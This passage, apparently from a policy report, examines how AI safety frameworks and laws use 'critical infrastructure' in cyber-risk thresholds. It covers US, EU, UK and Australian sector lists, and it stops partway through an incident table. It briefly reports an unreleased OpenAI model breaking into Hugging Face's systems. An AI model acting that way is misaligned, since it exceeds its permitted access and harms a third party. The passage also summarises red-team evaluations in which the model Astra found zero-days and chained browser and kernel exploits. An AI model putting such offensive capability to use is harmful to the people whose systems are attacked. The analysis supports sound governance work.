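Nearly every company also treats the discovery of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about, as a major sign of danger. Several refer to well-defended targets. The Forum notes that companies describe how much a model must help attackers as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without a common standard, and that there is limited consensus on what counts as best-practice security. Thresholds that leave out critical infrastructure are therefore still imprecise, but their vague terms describe things that a developer is better able to test.

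Most of the thresholds also concern unskilled attackers. The Forum points out that frameworks generally don't address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. This omission seems important for infrastructure, because disabling a well-defended power grid probably takes skill and patience that such groups already have. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, and OpenAI's thresholds don't depend on who the attacker is.

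### One OpenAI threshold, two amounts of harm

OpenAI has two cyber levels. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical in either of two ways:

- it can find and exploit zero-day flaws "of all severity levels" in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention;
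- it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Critical models need safeguards even during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so classifying a model as Critical rather than High can stop work on it.

The "severity levels" in the first condition describe software flaws, not the consequences of an attack. In the same document, OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It uses that definition to choose which categories of risk to track, including cybersecurity. Evaluators still have to apply the two conditions to determine whether a model is Critical.

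OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how loosely the amount of harm and the threshold are connected. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sets its bar for harm close to SB 53's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm, yet the newer document's highest cyber tier repeats the wording of the older one's Critical level almost exactly.

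OpenAI says the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and the overlap is not necessarily a mistake. A model that could break into well-defended systems everywhere might cause a billion dollars of damage or several hundred billion, but the wording of the threshold doesn't follow from either figure.

The newer document also describes cyber risk in terms close to the EU code's, as large-scale sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems". The code gives critical infrastructure as an example of such systems. OpenAI left out this example, which was the only guidance on which systems are critical.

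### How OpenAI judged Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. It released the model two days later, with restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

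OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of the flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two zero-day flaws by itself and used them.

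OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, and asked it to break into each. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts later found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. OpenAI reports that Astra built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine.

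These results are impressive, but they don't obviously involve "critical systems". If the term means the systems that run critical infrastructure, one would expect tests on the controllers in power stations and waterworks. OpenAI's explanation of the Critical level partly supports this reading, since it mentions hacking military and industrial systems. If the term instead means software that a great many people and organisations depend on, a popular browser clearly qualifies. The threshold doesn't make clear which reading is right.

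OpenAI's choice of tests fits the second reading better. There is a good case for it, because a flaw in a popular browser can give an attacker a way into thousands of organisations at once, including power companies and hospitals. But an attacker who gets into an engineer's computer may still have to reach a separate control network, understand the machinery and defeat its safety devices to damage a turbine. Browser tests provide little evidence about those steps.

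OpenAI could have avoided the question by relying on the second condition, which requires only "hardened targets". But in its September announcement, the company described the result in terms closer to the first condition, saying that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", though it left out the word "critical". In practice, the rating seems to have depended on how well defended the targets were and how little help the model needed.

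How well-defended a target must be is also a matter of judgement. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems. But Irregular did not see successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's findings, since the two companies ran different tests and "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". Still, someone who read the threshold strictly could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating.

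In this case, the loose wording probably led to more caution. OpenAI treated exploits for general-purpose software as sufficient and did not wait for evidence that Astra could shut down a power station. But a company under pressure to release a model could use the same wording to argue that a browser isn't a critical system and that the first condition doesn't apply, and an outsider would have trouble proving it wrong.

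On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The rewrite followed the Astra assessment and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, says the aim is to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. It does not mention a clearer definition of critical systems, and OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later using essentially the same two conditions as in April 2025.

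## How much of the economy do the lists cover?

When a document about AI mentions "critical infrastructure" or "critical systems" without defining the term, readers have to find a meaning elsewhere, and the official sector lists are the easiest place to look. The American list excludes very few organisations, while the European lists exclude many more, mostly because NIS2 leaves out small organisations.

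### Nearly every American organisation

The clearest statement of how broad the American list is comes from an unfinished regulation under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The act directs CISA to require some organisations to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It limits this duty to "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector", as defined in President Obama's 2013 directive. The directive lists the sixteen sectors without defining who belongs to them, so CISA had to settle that before it could propose a rule.

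In its April 2024 proposal, CISA concluded that the "overwhelming majority of entities" belong to one or more sectors. It relied on plans, written jointly by industry representatives and officials, that describe the kinds of organisation in each sector. Its examples of organisations that generally don't belong to any sector are law firms, advertising and graphic design firms, think tanks, political parties and public interest groups. Less obvious members include cemeteries and nursing homes in the healthcare sector, schools in the government facilities sector, and navigation locks and mine waste in the dams sector.

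In its cost estimates for the rule, CISA expected about 316,000 organisations to have reporting duties, and another 12.9 million in the sectors to spend some time finding out that they had none. The rule would therefore cover about 2.4 per cent of the roughly 13.2 million organisations in the sectors. CISA also cites a Census Bureau count of 8.1 million companies with at least one employee, so the 13.2 million presumably include many farms, public bodies and self-employed people.

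Under the proposal, an organisation in a sector would have to report incidents if it exceeded a size limit or met a criterion for its line of work. The largest groups that meet such a criterion are military contractors (about 72,000) and providers of communications services (about 64,000). There are about 95 operators of commercial nuclear reactors and fuel plants. CISA's table has no such criterion for commercial facilities, food and agriculture, or dams, so most organisations in those sectors would have to report only if they exceeded the size limit.

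Even the narrowed group consists mainly of small organisations. CRN's *CISA*, a technology trade press report, puts the number of small entities at 310,855. CISA's table places about 31,600 organisations in the larger size class, which implies fewer small ones, but by either count about nine in ten or more are small.

The proposed rule is not yet in force. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, a year after the statutory deadline, and was still there on 10 November. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, so the final rule may cover fewer organisations. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

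Some commenters wanted CISA to restrict the rule to critical infrastructure itself. CISA declined, partly because of the act's wording and partly because it needs many reports to spot trends and warn other potential victims. A report from a hotel chain can be as useful for this as one from a power company, since the same criminals may attack both with the same tools.

A list that helps an agency collect many reports is unlikely to suit a severity tier. CISA's main estimate was that the narrowed group would report about 15,800 substantial incidents a year. If a definition put all of them in its top tier, that tier would include about 43 incidents a day.

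### Restaurants, casinos and bicycle factories

The sector plans that CISA used also describe what the broadest sectors contain, with numbers from around 2014.

| Sector | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Food and agriculture | 2.1 million farms; more than 935,000 restaurants and other places that serve food; 114,000 supermarkets and food shops; 81,000 warehouses, factories and similar sites |
| Commercial facilities | 5.6 million rented apartment buildings; 1.1 million shops and shopping centres; 1 million office buildings; nearly 125,000 stadiums, cinemas, zoos and other venues; 52,000 hotels; nearly 1,400 casinos |
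| Healthcare and public health | Hospitals, doctors' and dentists' offices, health insurers, laboratories, drug makers, blood banks, funeral homes and crematoriums |

The commercial facilities sector is the hardest to reconcile with the word "critical". Its eight subsectors are entertainment and media (which includes film studios), casinos, hotels, outdoor events, public assembly, real estate, shops and sports leagues.

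The sector exists with good reason, because its members mostly run places open to the public, where a bomb or a gunman could kill many people, and officials want someone to help managers of places like stadiums plan for that. But the list doesn't distinguish between kinds of attack, so hackers who disable a stadium's ticketing system have also attacked a member of the sector, although the worst result might be a postponed match.

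The second NIS2 annex, "other critical sectors", does not include stadiums, casinos or film studios. Its food sector is also narrower than the American one, covering wholesale distribution and industrial production but not restaurants. Legislators defined most of its manufacturing sector using broad divisions of the EU's standard classification of industries. The division for "other transport equipment" includes shipyards, aircraft factories and bicycle makers. The divisions for electronics and electrical equipment include makers of wristwatches and kitchen appliances, so a company with a hundred employees that makes electric kettles is an "important" entity in a critical sector.

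The NIS2 size rule limits how many organisations the directive covers. Bart Groothuis, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the directive, estimated in 2022 that it would affect around 160,000 organisations. The EU has more than 30 million businesses. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity agency expected the number of organisations it supervises to rise from about 4,500 to about 29,500. That is around one German business in a hundred, but nearly all the others are too small to qualify. The share among medium-sized and large companies must therefore be much higher.

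These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because the 13.2 million includes every American organisation in a sector, while the European 160,000 includes only those with legal duties. The 316,000 in the CIRCIA proposal is a closer American equivalent. An AI document that used the NIS2 annexes without the size rule would lose most of this narrowing, and would include even a bicycle workshop with six employees in a critical sector.

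### Seven in ten workers

The number of people who work in the sectors is another measure of their breadth. On 16 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump issued guidance that people in any "critical infrastructure industry" had a "special responsibility to maintain [their] normal work schedule" (quoted in Krebs, 2020, *Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response*). Christopher Krebs, then the director of CISA, wrote the memorandum to introduce a list of these workers. States and cities could use the list to decide whom to exempt from stay-at-home orders. CISA's *Identifying Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19* shows that the agency organized the guidance by the same sectors, including commercial facilities.

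LMI Institute's *Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers*, a resource for labour-market researchers, estimated that CISA's guidance covered more than 104 million workers, or 71 per cent of the American workforce. The share ranged from 48 per cent in the District of Columbia to around 75 per cent in Mississippi, Indiana and Kentucky. The institute matched CISA's descriptions to the government's 867 standard occupations and used official employment figures for each one. This method probably counts too many people, because if truck drivers are on the list for delivering food and medicine, for example, the total also includes drivers who deliver furniture.

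Estimates based on other definitions of an essential worker are much lower. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2020) estimated that nearly 50 million people, or 32 per cent of the workforce, were essential workers in 2018. It used the list in a proposal called the Essential Workers Bill of Rights, and identified workers by industry as well as occupation. The 71 per cent figure therefore depends a good deal on CISA's list and the method of counting.

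CISA's list was "intended to be overly inclusive", according to its *Identifying Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* (2020). That was sensible in March 2020, because leaving out the people who make bottle caps might have stopped a dairy, while including too many people only weakened the lockdown a little. In a severity tier, however, including too much does more damage than including too little.

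### Was Sony Pictures critical infrastructure?

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace attacked Sony Pictures, the Hollywood studio. They wiped thousands of computers and published unreleased films, private emails and the Social Security numbers of about 47,000 people. The following month they threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader. The big chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled the release, although it later put the film online and in fewer cinemas. The FBI concluded that the North Korean government was responsible.

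American officials had warned for years about attacks on critical infrastructure. The attack on Sony was one if judged by sector, since film studios and cinemas both belong to commercial facilities, but it almost certainly wasn't one under the 2001 statute. Sony expected to spend about $35 million on investigation and repairs that financial year, and losing a studio's computers, or even the whole studio, would not debilitate the United States.

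Yet officials considered the attack serious because a government had used hacking and threats to suppress a film, a concern that had little to do with infrastructure. Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, called it an attack on freedom of expression. Obama said that a foreign dictator should not be able to impose censorship in the United States, though he described the hack as vandalism rather than an act of war. If a criminal gang had wiped the same computers for money, the sector would have been the same, but the president would probably not have spoken about it.

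In April 2015, Obama signed an executive order that allowed sanctions against foreign hackers. One ground for sanctions was seriously compromising the services of an organisation in any of the sixteen sectors, but the hacking also had to pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy, or the country's economic health or financial stability. Hacking a film studio could easily meet the first condition, while the second would depend on the circumstances. The order used the list to describe possible targets and a separate test to determine which attacks were grave enough.

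### The list that Biden gave Putin

In May 2021, ransomware gangs with links to Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the American east coast, and the meat company JBS. President Joe Biden met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and told reporters afterwards that certain critical infrastructure should be "off limits to attack", by cyber or any other means. He said he had given Putin the list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure, from energy to water.

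Some critics complained that a list of forbidden targets implies permission to attack everything else. One answer is that hacking other targets remained illegal, and that asking for special restraint towards some targets doesn't excuse attacks on the rest. It is also hard to find many American targets outside the list, though a few of them matter to intelligence services. For example, CISA lists political parties among organisations that belong to no sector, and Russian military intelligence had stolen and leaked the Democratic Party's emails in 2016.

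Other critics thought that the list was too long to be a credible warning. A red line deters attackers only if they expect a response to crossing it. The United States might retaliate for an attack on the power grid, but it would not confront Moscow every time a gang encrypted a restaurant's bookings or a dentist's files. If most violations go unanswered, attackers may also doubt the threats that Washington does intend to carry out.

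The best defence of Biden's choice is that he was opening a negotiation. He said the two governments had agreed to have experts work on specific understandings of what was off limits. The sixteen sectors were public, officials had used them for years, and a president can hardly list individual substations at a summit. He also appealed to Putin's interests by asking how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. Anyone who defends the choice this way has to accept that the sectors were too broad to be the final list of forbidden targets, since the experts would still have had to choose the ones that mattered most.

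The available figures show no sign that criminals respected the list. According to FBI data cited in CISA's CIRCIA proposal, ransomware complaints from organisations in the sixteen sectors rose from 649 in 2021 to 870 in 2022. The 2022 complaints came from every sector except dams and nuclear reactors. These figures are weak evidence about whether a shorter list would have worked better, because reporting was voluntary, many of the attackers may have had nothing to do with Russia, and US-Russian relations collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

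### A grain cooperative argues with its attackers

Three months after the summit, the ransomware gang BlackMatter attacked New Cooperative, a farmers' cooperative in Iowa that buys grain and sells animal feed, and demanded $5.9 million. BlackMatter promised on its website not to attack certain targets, including hospitals and critical infrastructure such as power stations and water treatment plants.

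Screenshots of the negotiations, which soon appeared online, show the cooperative trying to invoke that promise. It told the gang that its software ran about 40 per cent of grain production and the feeding schedules of 11 million animals. It warned that a long outage would disrupt supplies of grain, pork and chicken. The attackers replied that their rules didn't cover the cooperative and that it produced too little to count as critical.

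New Cooperative clearly belonged to the food and agriculture sector. In October 2021, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency said in a warning about BlackMatter that the gang's victims included two organisations in that sector. But the cooperative and the gang were arguing about how much harm the outage would do. That is much closer to the test in the 2001 statute, although that test concerns harm to the whole United States rather than to Iowa.

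The gang had an obvious motive to set a high threshold, and the victim to set a low one. The company's sector was clear from the start, but that did not settle the question. Even an impartial judge would have struggled to decide, because the answer depended on how long the systems stayed down, whether farmers could buy feed elsewhere, and whether the 40 per cent figure was right. New Cooperative took its systems offline and found other ways to receive grain and distribute feed.

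### When the narrower legal test helps

Under American law, an organisation can belong to a critical infrastructure sector without owning any critical infrastructure, as CISA acknowledges. A casino, for example, belongs to a sector but would almost certainly fail the consequence test in the 2001 statute. A defender of the term "critical infrastructure" in AI documents could therefore object that examples like this confuse the sectors with the legal definition. Officials have sometimes overlooked the difference too, and the Congressional Research Service recounts how petting zoos ended up in a national database of critical assets.

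The reply works only if the AI document includes the test as well as the list, as California's SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both did. Under a document that refers only to the sixteen sectors, an attack on a casino counts as an attack on critical infrastructure.

Adding the word "sector" can widen a definition. CISA noted that Congress could have limited CIRCIA to the owners and operators of "critical infrastructure", a term that Obama's directive defines. Congress instead wrote "critical infrastructure sector", which CISA took to mean a much larger group. A regulator could read an AI law the same way. Drafters who add "sector" because it sounds more precise may therefore be removing the only test of consequences in their definition.

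When a document uses "critical infrastructure" without defining it, as the OECD does, readers can choose a definition. A cautious company might apply the whole sector list, while one that wants to release a model could insist on the test in the American statute, and both could cite an official source. The test in the EU's AI Act falls somewhere between the two.

It is harder to estimate how much the American test narrows coverage. CISA designed the CIRCIA criteria to focus mainly on organisations that own or operate critical infrastructure under the statutory definition, plus a small number of others. If so, the test might reduce 13.2 million organisations to about 316,000. This is a rough guide, because CISA selected organisations by size and type without assessing what would happen if each one failed. The 316,000 include about 12,000 education facilities, few of which could debilitate the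 country by closing. A strict reading of the statute would presumably leave far fewer organisations. But if drafters rely on the test and regulators apply it as broadly as CISA did, the top tier will still be very large.

The test can also exclude too much. The Congressional Research Service points out that an attack on a system outside the statutory definition may still pose a systemic risk, because many systems are connected. Suppose a small maintenance firm has remote access to the control rooms of a dozen power companies. The country could do without the firm, so its computers would probably fail the test, but an attacker might use them to reach all twelve companies. This attack would fall in a lower tier unless the definition also covered systems that an attacker can reach through the first victim.

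## What happens when a list changes or two countries' lists disagree?

Governments revise their sector lists every few years, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A hazard definition that borrows a list can therefore come to cover different attacks from the ones its authors intended. Countries also disagree about what belongs on a list, so the same attack can fall in the top tier in one country and outside it in another.

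### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference adopts another text as it stood on a particular date, while a moving reference adopts the version in force when someone applies the rule. Lawyers usually call these "static" and "dynamic" references.

Drafters often don't specify whether they mean a list as it stood when they cited it or as later amended, so courts have to decide. In American law, citing a statute by its title or section number generally adopts the text as it stood at the time, while referring to the law on a subject generally includes later changes. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). A 1945 law had given international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments' immunity was almost complete at the time but later became much narrower, and the court held that the organisations'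 immunity had narrowed as well.

EU drafters normally intend a reference to another law to include that law's later amendments. The AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure refers to the CER directive, so an amendment to the directive's definition would probably also change which AI incidents count as serious. When the EU replaces a directive, it generally redirects the old references to the new one. NIS2 replaced the first network-security directive, from 2016, and under one of its final articles, references to the old directive count as references to NIS2. A document that cited the first directive when it covered seven sectors may now refer to eighteen.

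A fixed reference can become outdated. Suppose a British AI guideline reserved its top tier for attacks on the critical national infrastructure sectors "as of 1 January 2023". Data centres joined the British list in September 2024, so an attack that disabled the country's largest data centre would fall outside the tier unless it also disrupted something on the older list. This matters more for statutes that may stay unchanged for decades than for company frameworks, which developers revise every year or so.

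If an AI rule refers to the current version of a sector list, the infrastructure agency that maintains the list can change the rule without intending to. Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, some states incorporated CISA's advisory list of essential workers by reference into their rules on workplace closures, which gave the list legal force there. On 28 March 2020, nine days after publishing the first version, CISA added workers at gun shops, among others. In a state whose order followed the current version, that edit could reopen gun shops without any decision by the governor.

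The officials who maintain a sector list mostly consider which companies should share threat warnings and which agency should help them. They have little reason to ask whether adding an industry will oblige an AI developer to withhold a model. If they knew it could, they might hesitate to add an industry that needed help. AI hazard definitions that automatically follow changes to the list could therefore also make the list less useful for its original purpose.

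A definition that follows the American list as it changes also shifts power to the president. Congress would have to pass a law to change the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, but the sixteen sectors come from a presidential memorandum, NSM-22. The Congressional Research Service points out that a later administration can rescind or modify the memorandum without Congress.

CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents, refers to sectors "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21". The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* quotes this wording in a critique of basing AI regulation on the American list. Because NSM-22 kept the directive's sectors, nobody has had to decide whether the law now follows the memorandum or still refers to the 2013 list. If a president added a seventeenth sector, companies in it would need to know whether the law covers them.

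### How the lists have grown

President Clinton's 1998 directive assigned eight agencies to work with industries such as banking, water supply, transport and electric power. President George W. Bush expanded the scheme in 2003, and his administration added critical manufacturing in 2008, for a total of eighteen sectors. President Obama's 2013 directive reduced the total to sixteen, mainly by merging categories. For example, postal services moved into transportation systems and national monuments into government facilities, so the number of sectors is a poor measure of how much the list covers.

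A sector can also gain members while the list of sectors stays the same. On 6 January 2017, Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, designated election infrastructure as critical, including voting machines, voter registration databases and polling places. Russian interference in the 2016 election had made officials worry about all of these. He made elections a subsector of government facilities, so there were still sixteen sectors. An AI rule tied to "the sixteen sectors as of 2013" might or might not cover a hacked voter database, depending on whether its drafters meant to fix only the sectors' names or also their contents. To remove the ambiguity, the rule would also have to specify what each sector includes.

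In 2022, CISA raised the possibility of adding two sectors, space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology, such as biotechnology). The White House added neither in NSM-22. According to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024), a senior official said that "space is really a part of so many different sectors" that separating it did not make sense for the time being. Even without a space sector, an attack on a navigation satellite could meet the 2001 consequence test. Under a definition based only on sector names, readers would have to find another sector that covers the satellite.

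Lists elsewhere have mostly expanded. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covered electricity, gas, water and ports in 2018, and amendments in 2021 extended it to eleven sectors. When the British government added data centres, its first new designation since 2015, it promised the industry a dedicated team of officials and closer contact with the security agencies. These benefits are sensible for an industry that many others depend on, but they don't imply that every attack on a data centre is grave.

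### American policy since 2025

In March 2025, DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had provided a legal framework for confidential talks between companies and officials since 2006. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Congress that some industry leaders afterwards cancelled meetings and declined to share a cyber working group's findings.

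A few days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which calls for state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. The order also told the national security adviser to review federal infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, and recommend which to revise or replace. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find none of the resulting policy documents, so the sixteen sectors remained in place under NSM-22.

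On 1 July 2026, DHS published a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) as the council's replacement (Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026)). Its four kinds of council cover single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. It will run for two years at a time. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the liability protections that had made companies willing to talk under the old framework.

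CISA now has more control over who takes part. The old sector councils largely organised themselves, but under ANCHOR-CI, CISA approves councils and their members, and its director can appoint more. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official, suggests that the new industry councils may suit cloud providers, space companies and data centre operators, which have never fitted neatly into one sector.

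Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, went further and told CyberScoop that the director can add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, a moving reference could put a company in an AI rule's top tier because CISA wanted it to attend a meeting. A drafter might try to avoid this by distinguishing between belonging to a sector and sitting on its council, but an outsider may have trouble telling which of the two CISA has decided.

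The agency also relies less on sectors than it once did. Nick Andersen, its acting director, said it was concentrating on the "crown jewels", the specific systems whose disruption would do most damage, rather than treating whole industries as critical (GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). That seems a better way to judge severity. But if the White House eventually replaced the sectors with a confidential list of assets, an AI law that referred to "the current critical infrastructure sectors" would refer to nothing, or to a list that developers could not see.

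### Should AI become a sector?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the most detailed proposal for a seventeenth sector in *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026). It asks the president to designate an AI sector of organisations, facilities and technologies whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. The sector would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

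The group applies a test that CISA proposed in 2021. A new sector should be added only if its assets serve a common function, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules are inadequate, and its companies would benefit from coordination. The group argues that disruption would be debilitating mainly because a few developers supply the models on which many other products depend, so one compromised model could spread the same weakness to hospitals, banks and government offices. It also says no existing regime deals adequately with dangers such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the poisoning of training data.

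The evidence that an AI outage would be debilitating is weaker. The group cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI several times a week or daily, but people use many tools every day that they could do without for a week. The evidence for data centres is better. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud service disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies for less than a day, and Montgomery says it may have cost the global economy billions of dollars. In March 2026, an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data centre left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. Both cases show how much people rely on cloud computing generally, but they provide little evidence about the effects of losing access to a language model.

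That gap may be closing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American infrastructure, with adoption outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects officials eventually to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But he also said the existing sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, which is a reason to doubt that adding another would achieve much by itself.

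Andersen objects that AI is a product of critical infrastructure. He thinks the data centres and communications networks behind it are "probably critical", and those already belong at least partly to the information technology and communications sectors. Hayden expects departments to fight over who would lead an AI sector. An industry executive quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) saw value in closer coordination among data centre owners, though the article casts doubt on whether designation would solve the problem.

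Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to distinguish AI from space, which it says other agencies already regulated. But the official said space was left out because it was part of so many sectors. That reason applies at least as well to AI, because the group's own case depends on how deeply AI has spread into all the other sectors.

Some critics distrust the motives behind the campaign. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) presents the designation as a way for the industry to get funding and exchange information about American citizens with law enforcement. Whether or not that is fair, the dispute is about subsidies, surveillance and which department is in charge, and hardly anyone in it is asking how severe an attack on an AI company would be.

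### How designation would change an AI rule

Suppose a framework puts a model in its top tier if the model could help an amateur attack "an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector", and that this definition always uses the current list of sectors. If AI were added to the list, the tier would include any model that could help an amateur attack an AI company. Stealing the weights of a leading model would count as such an attack, as it arguably should, but so would deleting the files of a six-person start-up whose AI writes product descriptions.

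Tricking a small company's chatbot into ignoring its instructions might also count as an attack. Many ordinary chatbots can help an amateur write a message that does this, so if the framework counted such tricks, nearly every capable model would belong in the top tier.

The formal change in the United States would be smaller than it appears, because AI developers make software and most of them probably already belong to the information technology sector. A definition that covers all sixteen sectors would therefore have included the garden furniture start-up before any designation. The change would be greater for a rule that names only some sectors but requires new ones to be added, or in a country such as Britain, whose list includes data centres but has no general sector for software. A definition that uses the 2001 consequence test would not change automatically, since losing the start-up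 would still not debilitate the country. However, a regulator might wrongly treat the designation as proof that AI companies pass the test.

A further problem for definitions of AI incidents is that an AI system can be both the cause of the harm and the thing harmed. The OECD sets no minimum for a disruption, so a country that treated a popular model as critical infrastructure might have to count a fault that took it offline for ten minutes as an incident, even if the worst effect was a delay.

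Americans for Responsible Innovation also expects designation to bring AI companies under CIRCIA's reporting rules. That assumes the law's reference to the 2013 directive covers later changes to the sector list. A company that didn't want to report could argue that Congress named a specific directive, which doesn't list AI as a sector. CISA could reply that the company was already in the information technology sector, and this would probably be the stronger argument.

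### Five targets on four lists

The table shows whether the American sectors, NIS2, the British list of critical national infrastructure sectors and the Australian act include the lines of work of five kinds of organisation. It does not apply size limits or further tests, which would exclude many individual organisations.

| Target | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
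| Car maker | Yes: critical manufacturing | Yes: manufacturing | No | No |
| Supermarket chain | Yes: food and agriculture | Only for wholesale or industrial food production | Yes: food | Yes: food and grocery |
| University laboratory | Yes: education, within government facilities | Usually not, but a member state can include it | No, unless its work falls in another sector | Yes: higher education and research |
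| Data centre | Yes: information technology and communications | Yes: digital infrastructure, if it serves outside customers | Yes, since 2024 | Yes: data storage or processing |
| Election office | Yes, since 2017 | Unclear for a national office; a local one only if the state includes it | Possibly, within government | No |

Only the data centre is clearly on all four lists. Much of the disagreement arises because the lists serve different purposes. Including universities has few consequences in the United States, where membership of a sector mostly brings advice and meetings. NIS2 imposes duties and fines, and its research category excludes educational institutions unless a member state decides otherwise. In Australia, the heavier duties apply only to particular classes of asset within the listed sectors. For supermarkets, the regulations name a handful of companies, including Coles and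 Woolworths.

An AI developer that sells its model in all four places has no obvious way to combine the lists. All five targets are critical infrastructure if it counts anything that appears on at least one list, but only the data centre is if it requires a clear place on all four. It could use the law of the country where the attack happens, but a data centre in Ireland may serve a hospital in Ohio, and an attacker in a third country can disable both at once.

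Depending on the sector list it uses, a definition can include one attack and leave out a much costlier one, as two British cases show. In spring 2025, hackers disrupted Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, which both sell food and so fall within a listed sector. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated the combined cost at £270 million to £440 million. That autumn, another attack stopped production at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The centre estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Car making is on the American and EU lists but not the British one. A definition based on the British list would therefore have put the supermarket attacks in the top tier and left out the Jaguar Land Rover attack, which cost at least four times as much.

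## Does membership of a listed sector show that an attack is severe?

Membership of a sector on the American list shows almost nothing about an attack's severity. All ten incidents compared below hit at least one of the list's sixteen sectors. They range from a break-in at a small water authority that did not interrupt the water supply to a malware outbreak that cost more than $10 billion worldwide. Only three of the ten cost more than $1 billion, and none is known to have killed or seriously injured 50 people.

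### Ten incidents and two outages

The table applies the American list to every incident, including those in other countries. The last two rows are outages that officials have not attributed to an attack, included to indicate how much harm ordinary technical failures can do.

| Incident | American sector | Deaths | Cost | Duration | People or organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Several, including transportation, healthcare and food | None known | More than $10 billion | Days to weeks | Organisations in more than 60 countries |
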